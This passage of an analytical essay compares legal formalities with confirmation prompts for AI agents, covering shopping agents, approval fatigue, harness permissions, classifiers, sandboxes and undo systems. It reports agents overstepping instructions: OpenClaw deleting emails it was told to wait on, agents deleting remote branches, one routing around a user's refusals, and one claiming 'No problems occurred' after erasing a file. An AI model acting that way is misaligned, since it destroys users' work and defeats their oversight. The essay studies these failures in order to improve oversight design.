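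A spending cap limits how much a bad decision can cost, much like the maximum sum that a French guarantor has to write down. A list of approved merchants stops the agent from buying from fake sellers, which a cap can't do. Neither would stop the agent from buying a €186 ticket for the wrong weekend from a genuine airline. Nora would therefore still want to approve flights herself, though she might be happy to let it reorder coffee without asking.

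Many people seem to want this kind of control. Pinsent Masons' *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce* cites a study by the consultancy Bain in which about half of American consumers said they weren't ready to let an agent handle a whole purchase without them.

### Whether an agent can bind its principal

When one person (the agent) buys something for another (the principal), the principal is bound if the agent had authority. *Actual authority* is the authority the principal gave the agent. It can be express, as when she asks for two concert tickets at up to $400 each, or implied, as when she asks for her regular groceries every Sunday and leaves the details to the agent. *Apparent authority* depends on what the principal has led the seller to believe. If a company has let its buyer order from a supplier for years and then privately forbids orders above €200, a supplier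 who doesn't know about the limit can usually still hold the company to a larger order.

Pinsent Masons thinks that these principles will have to govern sales made through AI agents in England, although software has no legal personality there and can't be a party to a contract. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that American courts had not yet applied them to autonomous AI systems.

Suppose Nora's agent ignores her €200 limit and pays €486. It had no actual authority to spend that much. The airline will argue that it had apparent authority, because Nora let it use her account and saved card, and the airline did not know about the limit. A mandate that the airline can read would defeat that argument, because the airline could not reasonably believe the agent was allowed to exceed a limit stated there. This is probably the best legal reason for a buyer to want signed mandates, which otherwise mainly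 give merchants evidence against her. Nora could still lose this protection by taking the flight, because a principal who accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal normally *ratifies* it.

Nearly every American state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Under section 14, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A buyer in Ohio therefore can't get out of a purchase simply because she never saw what her AI agent put in the basket.

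Section 10 lets a person undo a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She has to report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. Someone who types 11 tickets instead of 1 on a website with no review page can therefore cancel. If the site has a review page, she can't use this rule, even if she never looked at the page. The page thus protects the seller, much as the solicitor's confirmation protects a bank that takes a guarantee.

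The section is a poor fit for purchases made by a buyer's own AI agent. If the airline runs the agent and the buyer gives it the wrong date, she has made a mistake in dealing with the airline's system. But if her own agent picks the wrong date on the airline's site, she made no mistake on the site herself, and the airline's review page gave the agent a chance to correct the date. A court could interpret the section broadly enough to cover her, but the section was written for people who mistype, and she may have to rely on the general law of mistake.

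### Terms that only the agent reads

British retailers must tell consumers about matters such as cancellation rights and returns before they buy. If an AI agent makes the purchase, the agent may be the only one to receive this information. Pinsent Masons thinks that informing the agent is probably not enough, because the law requires the consumer to understand the information, and regulators may insist that the consumer actually knew it. The European order-button rule raises a similar problem, since the agent may press the button instead of the consumer.

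Pinsent Masons suggests that retailers could require the agent to report back that the buyer has understood the terms. This would protect retailers but probably do little for buyers. Hardly anyone in the study of software shoppers opened the licence agreement. If a prompt asked Nora to confirm that she had understood twelve pages of conditions, she would click it without reading them, and the extra step would remove some of the benefit of having an agent.

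An agent could do better by reading all the terms and telling her about the ones she wouldn't expect, such as a non-refundable fare or the airline's €55 charge to print a boarding pass at the airport. This is close to what the Ontario court expected of the car rental company in *Tilden*. This approach works only if the agent chooses well which terms to report and its provider has no reason to hide a term that might put her off.

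The merchant could also send the important points in a form meant for people. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the merchant returns a list of the items and any messages to show the customer. A regulator could require this response to always include a few facts, such as whether the buyer can cancel.

### Who pays for the wrong ticket

American law limits cardholders' losses from payments they did not authorise, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if they notify the bank properly. The card networks often reduce these limits to zero. The bank refunds the customer first. It can then recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant has enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment.

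These rules work well if a criminal takes over Nora's account and buys himself a flight to Lisbon. They help much less if the agent stays within its authority and chooses badly. If it books a €186 flight for the wrong weekend, she has still authorised it to spend that much on a flight. She also can't use the EU's fourteen-day right of withdrawal, which would normally cover a shirt but doesn't apply to plane tickets. A prompt before payment is therefore more useful for the flight than for the shirt.

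The hardest disputes are about whether the agent had authority at all. Banks in many countries have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, and Hogan Lovells points out that a customer can plausibly say her agent bought something she never asked for. Without a record of what she asked for, the bank can't easily tell whether she is telling the truth or has changed her mind. The firm thinks new legislation may be needed to share the losses fairly.

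Pinsent Masons advises retailers to add terms on authority, ratification and liability for agents' purchases. A retailer might even state that anything an agent buys through a customer's account counts as authorised. If that term is valid, the customer owes the retailer the price, but her agreement with the retailer can't remove her statutory protection against her bank. The bank might therefore refund her and take the money back from the retailer, which would then have to pursue her for the price under its own terms.

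The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would improve the records. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would have NIST, the government's standards institute, identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment. NIST's early work on agents' identity also starts with agents that operate inside organisations and leaves consumers' shopping agents for later.

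Even with better records, disputes would mostly be between the customer, her bank and the merchant, although the agent's provider decides how the agent interprets instructions and when it checks with the customer. Pinsent Masons notes that under UK consumer law the retailer remains responsible even for some of the agent's mistakes, such as overlooking an extra fee. The German hotel was in a similar position when it stood to lose its cancellation fee because of the wording on Booking.com's button.

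It would make more sense for the provider to pay when its agent breaks a limit that the user clearly set, such as "under €200" or "do not buy". The provider can best prevent such mistakes and can spread the cost over millions of purchases. But a provider facing this liability could also protect itself by asking Nora to approve everything, and the more often it asked, the less her approval would show that she had checked the purchase.

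## Approving irreversible steps by AI agents at work

An agent booking a flight might ask for approval once or twice. A coding agent can run hundreds of commands on a developer's computer in one session, and some of them may delete files, send data to other people or change a live website. Having to approve every command would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save, but if the agent never asks, the developer may lose work that can't be recovered.

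### How an agent decides when to ask

Products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor combine an AI model with a program called a *harness*. The model generates a command, and the harness runs it, blocks it or asks the user. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order for these checks. Deny rules come first and block an action unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and the harness asks the user about the rest. A company might forbid its agent to access the customer database, let it read project files freely, and have it ask before installing software. The rules depend on how easily someone could reverse an action and how much damage it could do.

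Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files, has a published test for when to ask. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, explain that the developer labels each type of action in advance:

- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling down a page. The agent goes ahead.
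- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button. A second AI model looks at the particular action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

The third category is necessary because one click may open a menu while another may submit a job application. The labels are still crude. For example, the user has to approve an upload to a private folder even though it is easy to delete.

When the harness asks for approval, the user can often choose how long that approval lasts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish approval of one action from permission for a session or longer. The longer permissions save time, but they are authorisations rather than explicit confirmations, because the user agrees to commands she hasn't seen yet.

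Many people give AI agents far more permission than they probably intend. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which allows it to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

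### Too many prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which makes the tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. These numbers don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were safe.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

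The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative to prompts. The artificial setting could easily explain the low overall rate, but it is a weaker explanation for why people did worse later in the session, which looks like approval fatigue.

Developers' own accounts are more favourable. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they take more care over requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and the true figure may be higher because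 people don't always notice or admit this. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions less often than new users and interrupt it more. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users interrupt it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users, according to Anthropic's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction, and the figures don't show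 whether they interrupt at the moments that matter.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports about AI agents damaging, losing or leaking files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, and the rest described ways that harm could happen. Problems with user review were a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the confirmation prompt hadn't given the user enough information. Some reports involved both problems.

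The figures come from complaints, so they don't measure how often agents damage files. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218, and the user was not the most common source of trouble.

Approval fatigue also makes past approvals less reliable evidence of what people want. Some designers propose agents that learn from past approvals when to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who repeatedly clicks "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so an agent that treated those clicks as a preference would learn to ask for approval less often from people who had stopped reading the requests.

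### Commands whose effects nobody can see

Harriet L'Estrange could have discovered the exclusion clause by reading her contract, but a developer asked to approve the command `python3 setup.py` can't tell what it will do from the command alone, because it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. To give an informed answer, he would have to open that file and understand it.

Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt that Codex showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt contained a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, changed the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that made the change. A user who chose that option would have approved a trivial edit and given up the chance to review more important edits made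 with the same command.

Fixed rules that match only the wording of a command have a similar weakness. A rule that blocks the usual command for deleting a file doesn't stop a program from deleting it another way.

The agent often can't supply the missing information, because it may not detect the damage either. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it continued as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent produced the message "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

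Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should include whether and how the user could undo an action. That would help with a question such as "Delete 40 files?", where the right answer may depend mostly on whether there is a backup. It would help less with a script whose effects the harness can't predict.

### Harmless steps with a harmful result

An approval prompt can mislead even when it accurately describes the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks whether it may send `report.csv` to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user says yes and discloses the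 invoice rows she wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would prevent this. They recruited 80 volunteers, gave each of them one of four screens, and asked them to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
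| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen showed the user's original restriction verbatim, with a note that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. She had to decide for herself whether that was allowed.

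Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

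The better screens also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, someone who received 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on the short descriptions or 55 minutes on the fourth screen. Few people would keep that up, especially if, unlike in the experiment, nearly every request were safe. More informative prompts are therefore only likely to work if there are far fewer of them.

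People can also manipulate approvals deliberately, so that a user agrees to something other than what she thinks she is approving.

### An agent that did not wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting. Fortune (2026) reports that she then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox.

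A Meta director had tried the OpenClaw agent for weeks on a less important inbox, where it behaved well, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). She then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

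These reports rely on Yue's own posts. Dataconomy adds that the larger inbox had triggered a process that removed her instruction. Zhong and colleagues found the same kind of failure in 28 of their 290 reports. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness condenses the earlier part of a long session, and an instruction can disappear. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction, and some reports fall into both groups. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that the harness had removed.

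Yue's instruction to wait also carried no sanction if the model ignored it. A court can disregard a transfer made without the required deed, but nobody can restore a deleted email unless a copy survives. The harness therefore has to block the delete command until the user answers, rather than rely on the model to wait.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which other agents went further than their users intended. One agent misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of a project's code) from a remote server. Another tried to run a migration (a change to how data is organised) on a live database.

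Even when an agent asks for approval, it may not treat a refusal as the user intended. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but carried on working. The developer believed that it had found a way around the refusals. Agents are supposed to look for another route when something is blocked, which is often helpful. But a user who refuses to let an agent read a file of passwords may mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and pressing "deny" doesn't show which.

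### Letting software screen the routine actions

Anthropic's main response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Without a check, the agent can read files and can also edit files inside the project, since developers normally keep earlier versions of those. Most other actions go to a *classifier*, a separate AI model that decides whether to block them.

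The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect the decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then analyses at length only the actions it flags. After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer method. The user is prompted after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

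Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated a general instruction from the user as approval for it. A developer who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes to the code, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

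Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every request, and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Automatic screening can prevent damage, but unlike confirmation, when it allows a command it leaves no evidence that the user agreed and gives her no occasion to think.

The available evidence for having users write more detailed rules instead is discouraging. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on a model to review actions, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped less overreach than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask me", so they still got prompts, and they then approved most of the actions that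 went too far.

### Restricted environments, undo and plans

A *sandbox* limits which files a command can reach, though an agent can still delete everything inside the sandbox. This limit could prevent a lot of damage, since 42% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied affected something outside the project. But a strict sandbox also blocks legitimate work, such as running tests that need files stored elsewhere. Harnesses then offer to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off.

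Undo lets people judge what an agent has done instead of predicting what it will do. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the agent can inspect and reverse them. At the end, the user reviews the combined result and accepts or discards it, and her original files stay unchanged until she accepts.

On 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using the system noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, while asking the user fewer questions. These tests were small and run by the system's developers, but the approach deals with two of the problems with prompts, because the user sees effects rather than commands and sees them together.

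YoloFS can't recall a sent message or make a leaked password secret again, so it still prompts for approval before the agent reads sensitive files. An email agent would need a similar prompt before sending. Developers could also start approving the final review out of habit, particularly if it lists 300 changed files and they are in a hurry to finish.

Users can also approve a plan before work starts. Magentic-UI shows the user an editable, numbered list of steps in ordinary language and does nothing until she accepts it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, though they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

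A plan can also leave out details that matter. In the invoice example, "Send the auditor a summary" would have been a reasonable step, and the agent made its mistake while carrying it out. Checks during the task may catch such mistakes sooner. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished work, since one early error can force the agent to start again.

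### Whether people can still oversee agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that badly designed prompts are only part of the problem. The user has to judge the agent's steps while pursuing her own goal, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it. She also gets less practice at the work herself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when something goes wrong.

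Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and displays that help people regain their understanding of the task. They also want employers to train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and keep them practising their skills. Otherwise, they argue, "human oversight" mainly shifts responsibility to users without giving them the means to exercise it.

The studies of permission prompts support the part of this argument about attention, but they don't test whether supervising agents makes people worse at their jobs. Much of the evidence for that comes from other kinds of automation or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The concern is reasonable, but the tester experiment doesn't prove it, because the testers were losing concentration within a single session.

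Tool makers accept that approval fatigue is real. Anthropic argues that software should handle routine decisions because it catches more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts. Mozannar and colleagues, who built Magentic-UI, expect human involvement to remain essential, but they designed it to interrupt the user as little as possible and to let her take control whenever she wants.

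This is a good reply for routine prompts, because a check that most people fail, and fail more often as the day goes on, isn't worth keeping for its own sake. It is less convincing for the decisions that remain. If Claude Code asks a user only after blocking the agent three times in a row, the question will often be about an unusual problem in a session she may not have looked at for hours. She will need to know what she originally asked for, what the agent has done since, and what would happen if she approved. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who had all of that on one screen still approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

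## When a confirmation is worth its cost

Even a well-designed approval screen lets some unsafe requests through. Whether it is still worth having depends on how many mistakes it catches, how much harm those mistakes would do, and how much trouble the screen causes the user. The balance differs between a will, which a person may sign twice in her life, and a coding agent that asks for approval every few minutes.

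The table compares the ten cases. The frequencies are rough, and most of the requirements serve more than one function.

| Case | What is required | Main function | How often a person meets it | If it is missing | Whether the defect can be cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of Frauds | A signed note of certain contracts | Proof | Rarely, outside business | The contract is unenforceable | Sometimes, for example by delivering the goods |
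| Land, gifts and marriage | A signed document, deed, notary or ceremony | Caution | A few times in a lifetime | No binding contract or promise, or no legal marriage | Land and gifts sometimes, by performance or reliance; marriage hardly ever |
| Guarantees | A signed writing, and in England often a solicitor's confirmation | Caution | Once or twice, if ever | The guarantee fails, or the bank risks losing it | In Germany, by paying the debt |
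| Wills | A signature in front of two witnesses | Proof | A few times in a lifetime | The will has no effect | Where courts have a dispensing power |
| Signatures | A mark that identifies the signer and shows assent | Proof | Fairly often | Often nothing, since most contracts need no signature | Rarely necessary, since courts accept almost any mark |
| "Subject to contract" | Words showing that nobody is bound yet | Channeling | Rarely, except for lawyers and dealmakers | The parties may be bound too early | A court may still find that they didn't mean to be bound |
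| Cooling-off and waiting periods | Notice of a right to cancel, or a delay | Caution | Cancellation rights often, waits rarely | In the EU, the buyer gets up to a year longer to cancel | The contract stands unless the buyer cancels |
| Order buttons, banners and warnings | A clear label and a click | Channeling | Many times a week | Without the right order button, the consumer is not bound | The consumer can confirm the order later |
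| Purchases by AI agents | Approval of a described purchase, or a mandate | Caution and proof | Once or twice per purchase | The payment may go through anyway | The buyer can accept the purchase or seek a refund |
| Irreversible steps by AI agents | Approval of an action before it happens | Caution | Up to many times an hour | The action takes effect anyway | Only with a backup or an undo |

Most legal forms meant to make people careful are rare. Signatures and order buttons are much more common, but they can serve their main purpose even if nobody thinks hard about them. Approval prompts for AI agents at work are unusual because they are frequent and depend on the user paying attention each time.

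### How AI confirmation differs from legal form

If a promise lacks a required formality, a court can later refuse to enforce it, but declaring the deletion of Summer Yue's emails void would not have brought them back. Purchases fall between these two cases, because a bank can often reverse a payment but can't put Nora on a flight that left last Friday.

When a required written record is missing, the Statute of Frauds defeats honest claimants as well as liars, whereas an agent that skips a confirmation does no direct harm if it was going to do the right thing anyway.

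A signer also commits herself to her own decision, while a user checking an action the agent devised has to work out what it is about to do and compare that with what she asked for. In the simulated day from Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Thirty of them let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven participants let it post publicly that they were travelling. They seem to have judged whether each action was acceptable rather than whether they had requested it. Some of the 12 who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, so the approvals weren't necessarily all mistakes.

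Salerno and colleagues recommend that developers distinguish the agent's permissions from the user's request. It also helps if the user can change the proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user approves the proposed action. In the other, called "return of control", she can change its details or add information before it goes ahead, which makes her role closer to that of someone drafting her own contract.

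Frequent prompts are also easier to exploit than rare formalities. The same document reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. But someone who wants a false will signed can't easily dull the testator's attention by getting her to sign 200 harmless wills first.

### A simple rule

An agent should ask for confirmation when

p × L × d > c

where

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong;
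- *L* is the loss that asking could avert;
- *d* is the chance that the user notices the mistake and stops it;
- *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose an agent pays invoices for a small company, and one payment in 500 is wrong, so *p* is 0.002. Suppose also that the owner catches half of the mistakes when the agent asks her to confirm a payment, and that each question costs her $0.25 in time and distraction.

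| Loss if the payment is wrong | Chance she notices | Expected saving | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.25 | Yes |
| $20 | 0.5 | $0.02 | $0.25 | No |
| $500 | 0.1 | $0.10 | $0.25 | No |

In 1,000 payments of $500, about two would be wrong. If she caught one, she would save $500 for $250 worth of attention. With payments of $20, she would spend the same $250 to save $20. In the last row, needless prompts have made her careless, so asking costs more than it saves even though the stakes are as high as in the first row. Asking is worthwhile for losses above $250 if she catches half the mistakes, but only above $1,250 if she catches a tenth.

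*L* is often less than the price. If the agent orders a $500 coat in the wrong size and the shop takes it back for $15 postage, asking first could prevent a loss of about $15, plus some annoyance. Designers who can't quantify *L* can sort actions by reversibility and potential damage, as Huang and Zhou describe. They warn that overly coarse categories will block safe actions and that very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

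The cost of answering a prompt is fairly easy to estimate. Yan's participants took 142 seconds to answer their 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At the wage used in the cookie-banner study, that time is worth about eight cents, so an estimate of $0.25 per prompt also allows something for losing one's place in other work.

The chance of noticing a mistake is much less certain. It was about 0.6 for Yan's participants but less than 0.14 for the testers Anthropic hired. In the $500 example, asking is worthwhile only if the chance is above 0.25, which it was for Yan's participants but not for the testers. Real users are probably closer to the testers, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation went too far, which gave participants plenty of reason to look. If one payment in 500 is wrong and the owner approves ten a day, she will be shown a mistake only about once every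 50 days.

The simple rule also leaves out the cost of people refusing actions they should have allowed. When Yan's participants reviewed every action themselves, they blocked about 6% of the required ones. If each wrong refusal cost the company $5 in delay, this would add about $0.29 to the cost of a prompt, and even the $500 question would cost four cents more than it was worth. People would probably refuse less often if nearly every request were correct, but a designer who counts only the mistakes that prompts prevent will ask for confirmation too often.

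### Earlier and newer models of asking

Computer scientists have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

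Horvitz assigned a value to each choice, both for when she wanted the help and for when she didn't, and chose the option with the highest expected value. For example, suppose a wanted appointment is worth 10 points and an unwanted one costs 30. Asking is worth 8 points if she wants the appointment, because it takes a little longer, and costs 2 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth zero. If *q* is the chance that she wants the appointment, asking beats doing nothing when

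8q − 2(1 − q) > 0, or q > 0.2

and acting without asking beats asking when

10q − 30(1 − q) > 8q − 2(1 − q), or q > 0.93.

The program should therefore do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 93%, and act above 93%. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment is more annoying, so the program needs to be surer before it acts. The rule *p × L × d > c* applies to the upper threshold, where the agent chooses between asking and acting. It also accounts for the chance that the user answers without noticing the mistake, which Horvitz did not give a separate term.

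In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to questions with several possible answers. The agent estimates how good its decision would be after each answer, weights each result by the likelihood of that answer, and subtracts the value of deciding now. It asks only if the difference exceeds the cost of the question. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that Nora wants to fly on Friday and a 40% chance that she wants Saturday. The right day is worth €50 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. Booking Friday now has an expected value of €30. Asking her first raises it to €50, so the agent should ask if the question costs less than €20. If the agent would book the same flight whatever she said, the question is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is of her answer.

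This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, covering guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. But its estimates come from the language model. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) evaluates agents on planning problems that a conventional program can solve exactly, so that program, rather than a language model, can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

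A deployed agent has no such program to correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent accounts for the chance that the user will reject and correct its action, which it estimates from its own uncertainty. If it gives its most likely interpretation a 95% probability, it assumes a 5% chance of correction. This is reasonable if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy, but an agent that is confidently wrong will underestimate the chance of correction and seldom ask.

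Timing matters too, at least in theory. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that several earlier frameworks predict that a question's value depends on when the agent asks it, but don't measure this. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to put confirmations in a long task. Frequent confirmations take time, but when something has gone wrong, late ones mean more searching and more work to redo.

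In one of the paper's examples, an agent has five steps to complete, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. It gets all five right about 32% of the time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule is to check after the second, third and fifth. The checks are closer together where the agent is less reliable. In the paper's experiment, schedules of this kind reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The model minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, so it can't be used to decide when the agent should ask before sending a confidential file.

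### Prompts compete for attention

Suppose the agent in the invoice example makes ten payments of $500 and forty of $20 every day. If it asks only about the large ones and the owner catches half of the mistakes, the confirmations save an average of $5.00 a day and take $2.50 worth of her attention. If it asks about all fifty and she becomes so used to approving that she catches only a tenth of the mistakes, they save an average of $1.16 a day and take $12.50 worth of attention.

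The forty extra prompts waste her time and make her less attentive to the ten useful ones. The additional mistakes she misses on the large payments cost $4.00 a day, or $0.10 per extra prompt. A designer who applied the rule to one prompt at a time would overlook this cost.

*The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) treats every unnecessary warning as a *negative externality*, a harm to someone other than the person who causes it, because the warning uses up attention that other programs need. The paper considers a tax on the use of people's attention. The maker of an agent can instead limit how often it interrupts, which seems more practical than having a government tax every pop-up.

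Yan's results suggest that removing prompts doesn't make people more careful straight away. In one version of the experiment, a model handled the actions it judged safe and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who received all 18 prompts. However, the whole session took about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for much fatigue.

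*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) tested limits of one to three questions per task on eight AI models doing customer-service work. Each question counted as at least one unit of attention, and up to three if it was hard to read or not worth asking. The limits reduced the attention used by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they got with unlimited questions. When the agent checked each question against the user's earlier answers, attention use fell by another 13% with little loss of performance.

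The limit didn't apply to mandatory confirmations. This is sensible, since an agent that has already asked three questions about colour and size should still have to ask before making a large payment. But the study used simulated users, who don't get tired, so it can't show whether people would examine those confirmations more carefully if they were asked fewer questions.

Another problem for a person who runs several agents is that each agent knows only its own task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can search for the answer, ask the person, or do other work. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the company's records contain the answer, and a search would find it half the time if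 it were there, the chance of success falls from 25% on the first search to 17% on the second and 10% on the third.

They show that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone is always best, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 artificial cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and did 18–31% better than three standard rules. However, the model assumes the person's answers are always correct. That may be reasonable when an agent asks which time zone a report should use, but it is much less so when the person is approving her fiftieth command.

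### What the rule leaves out

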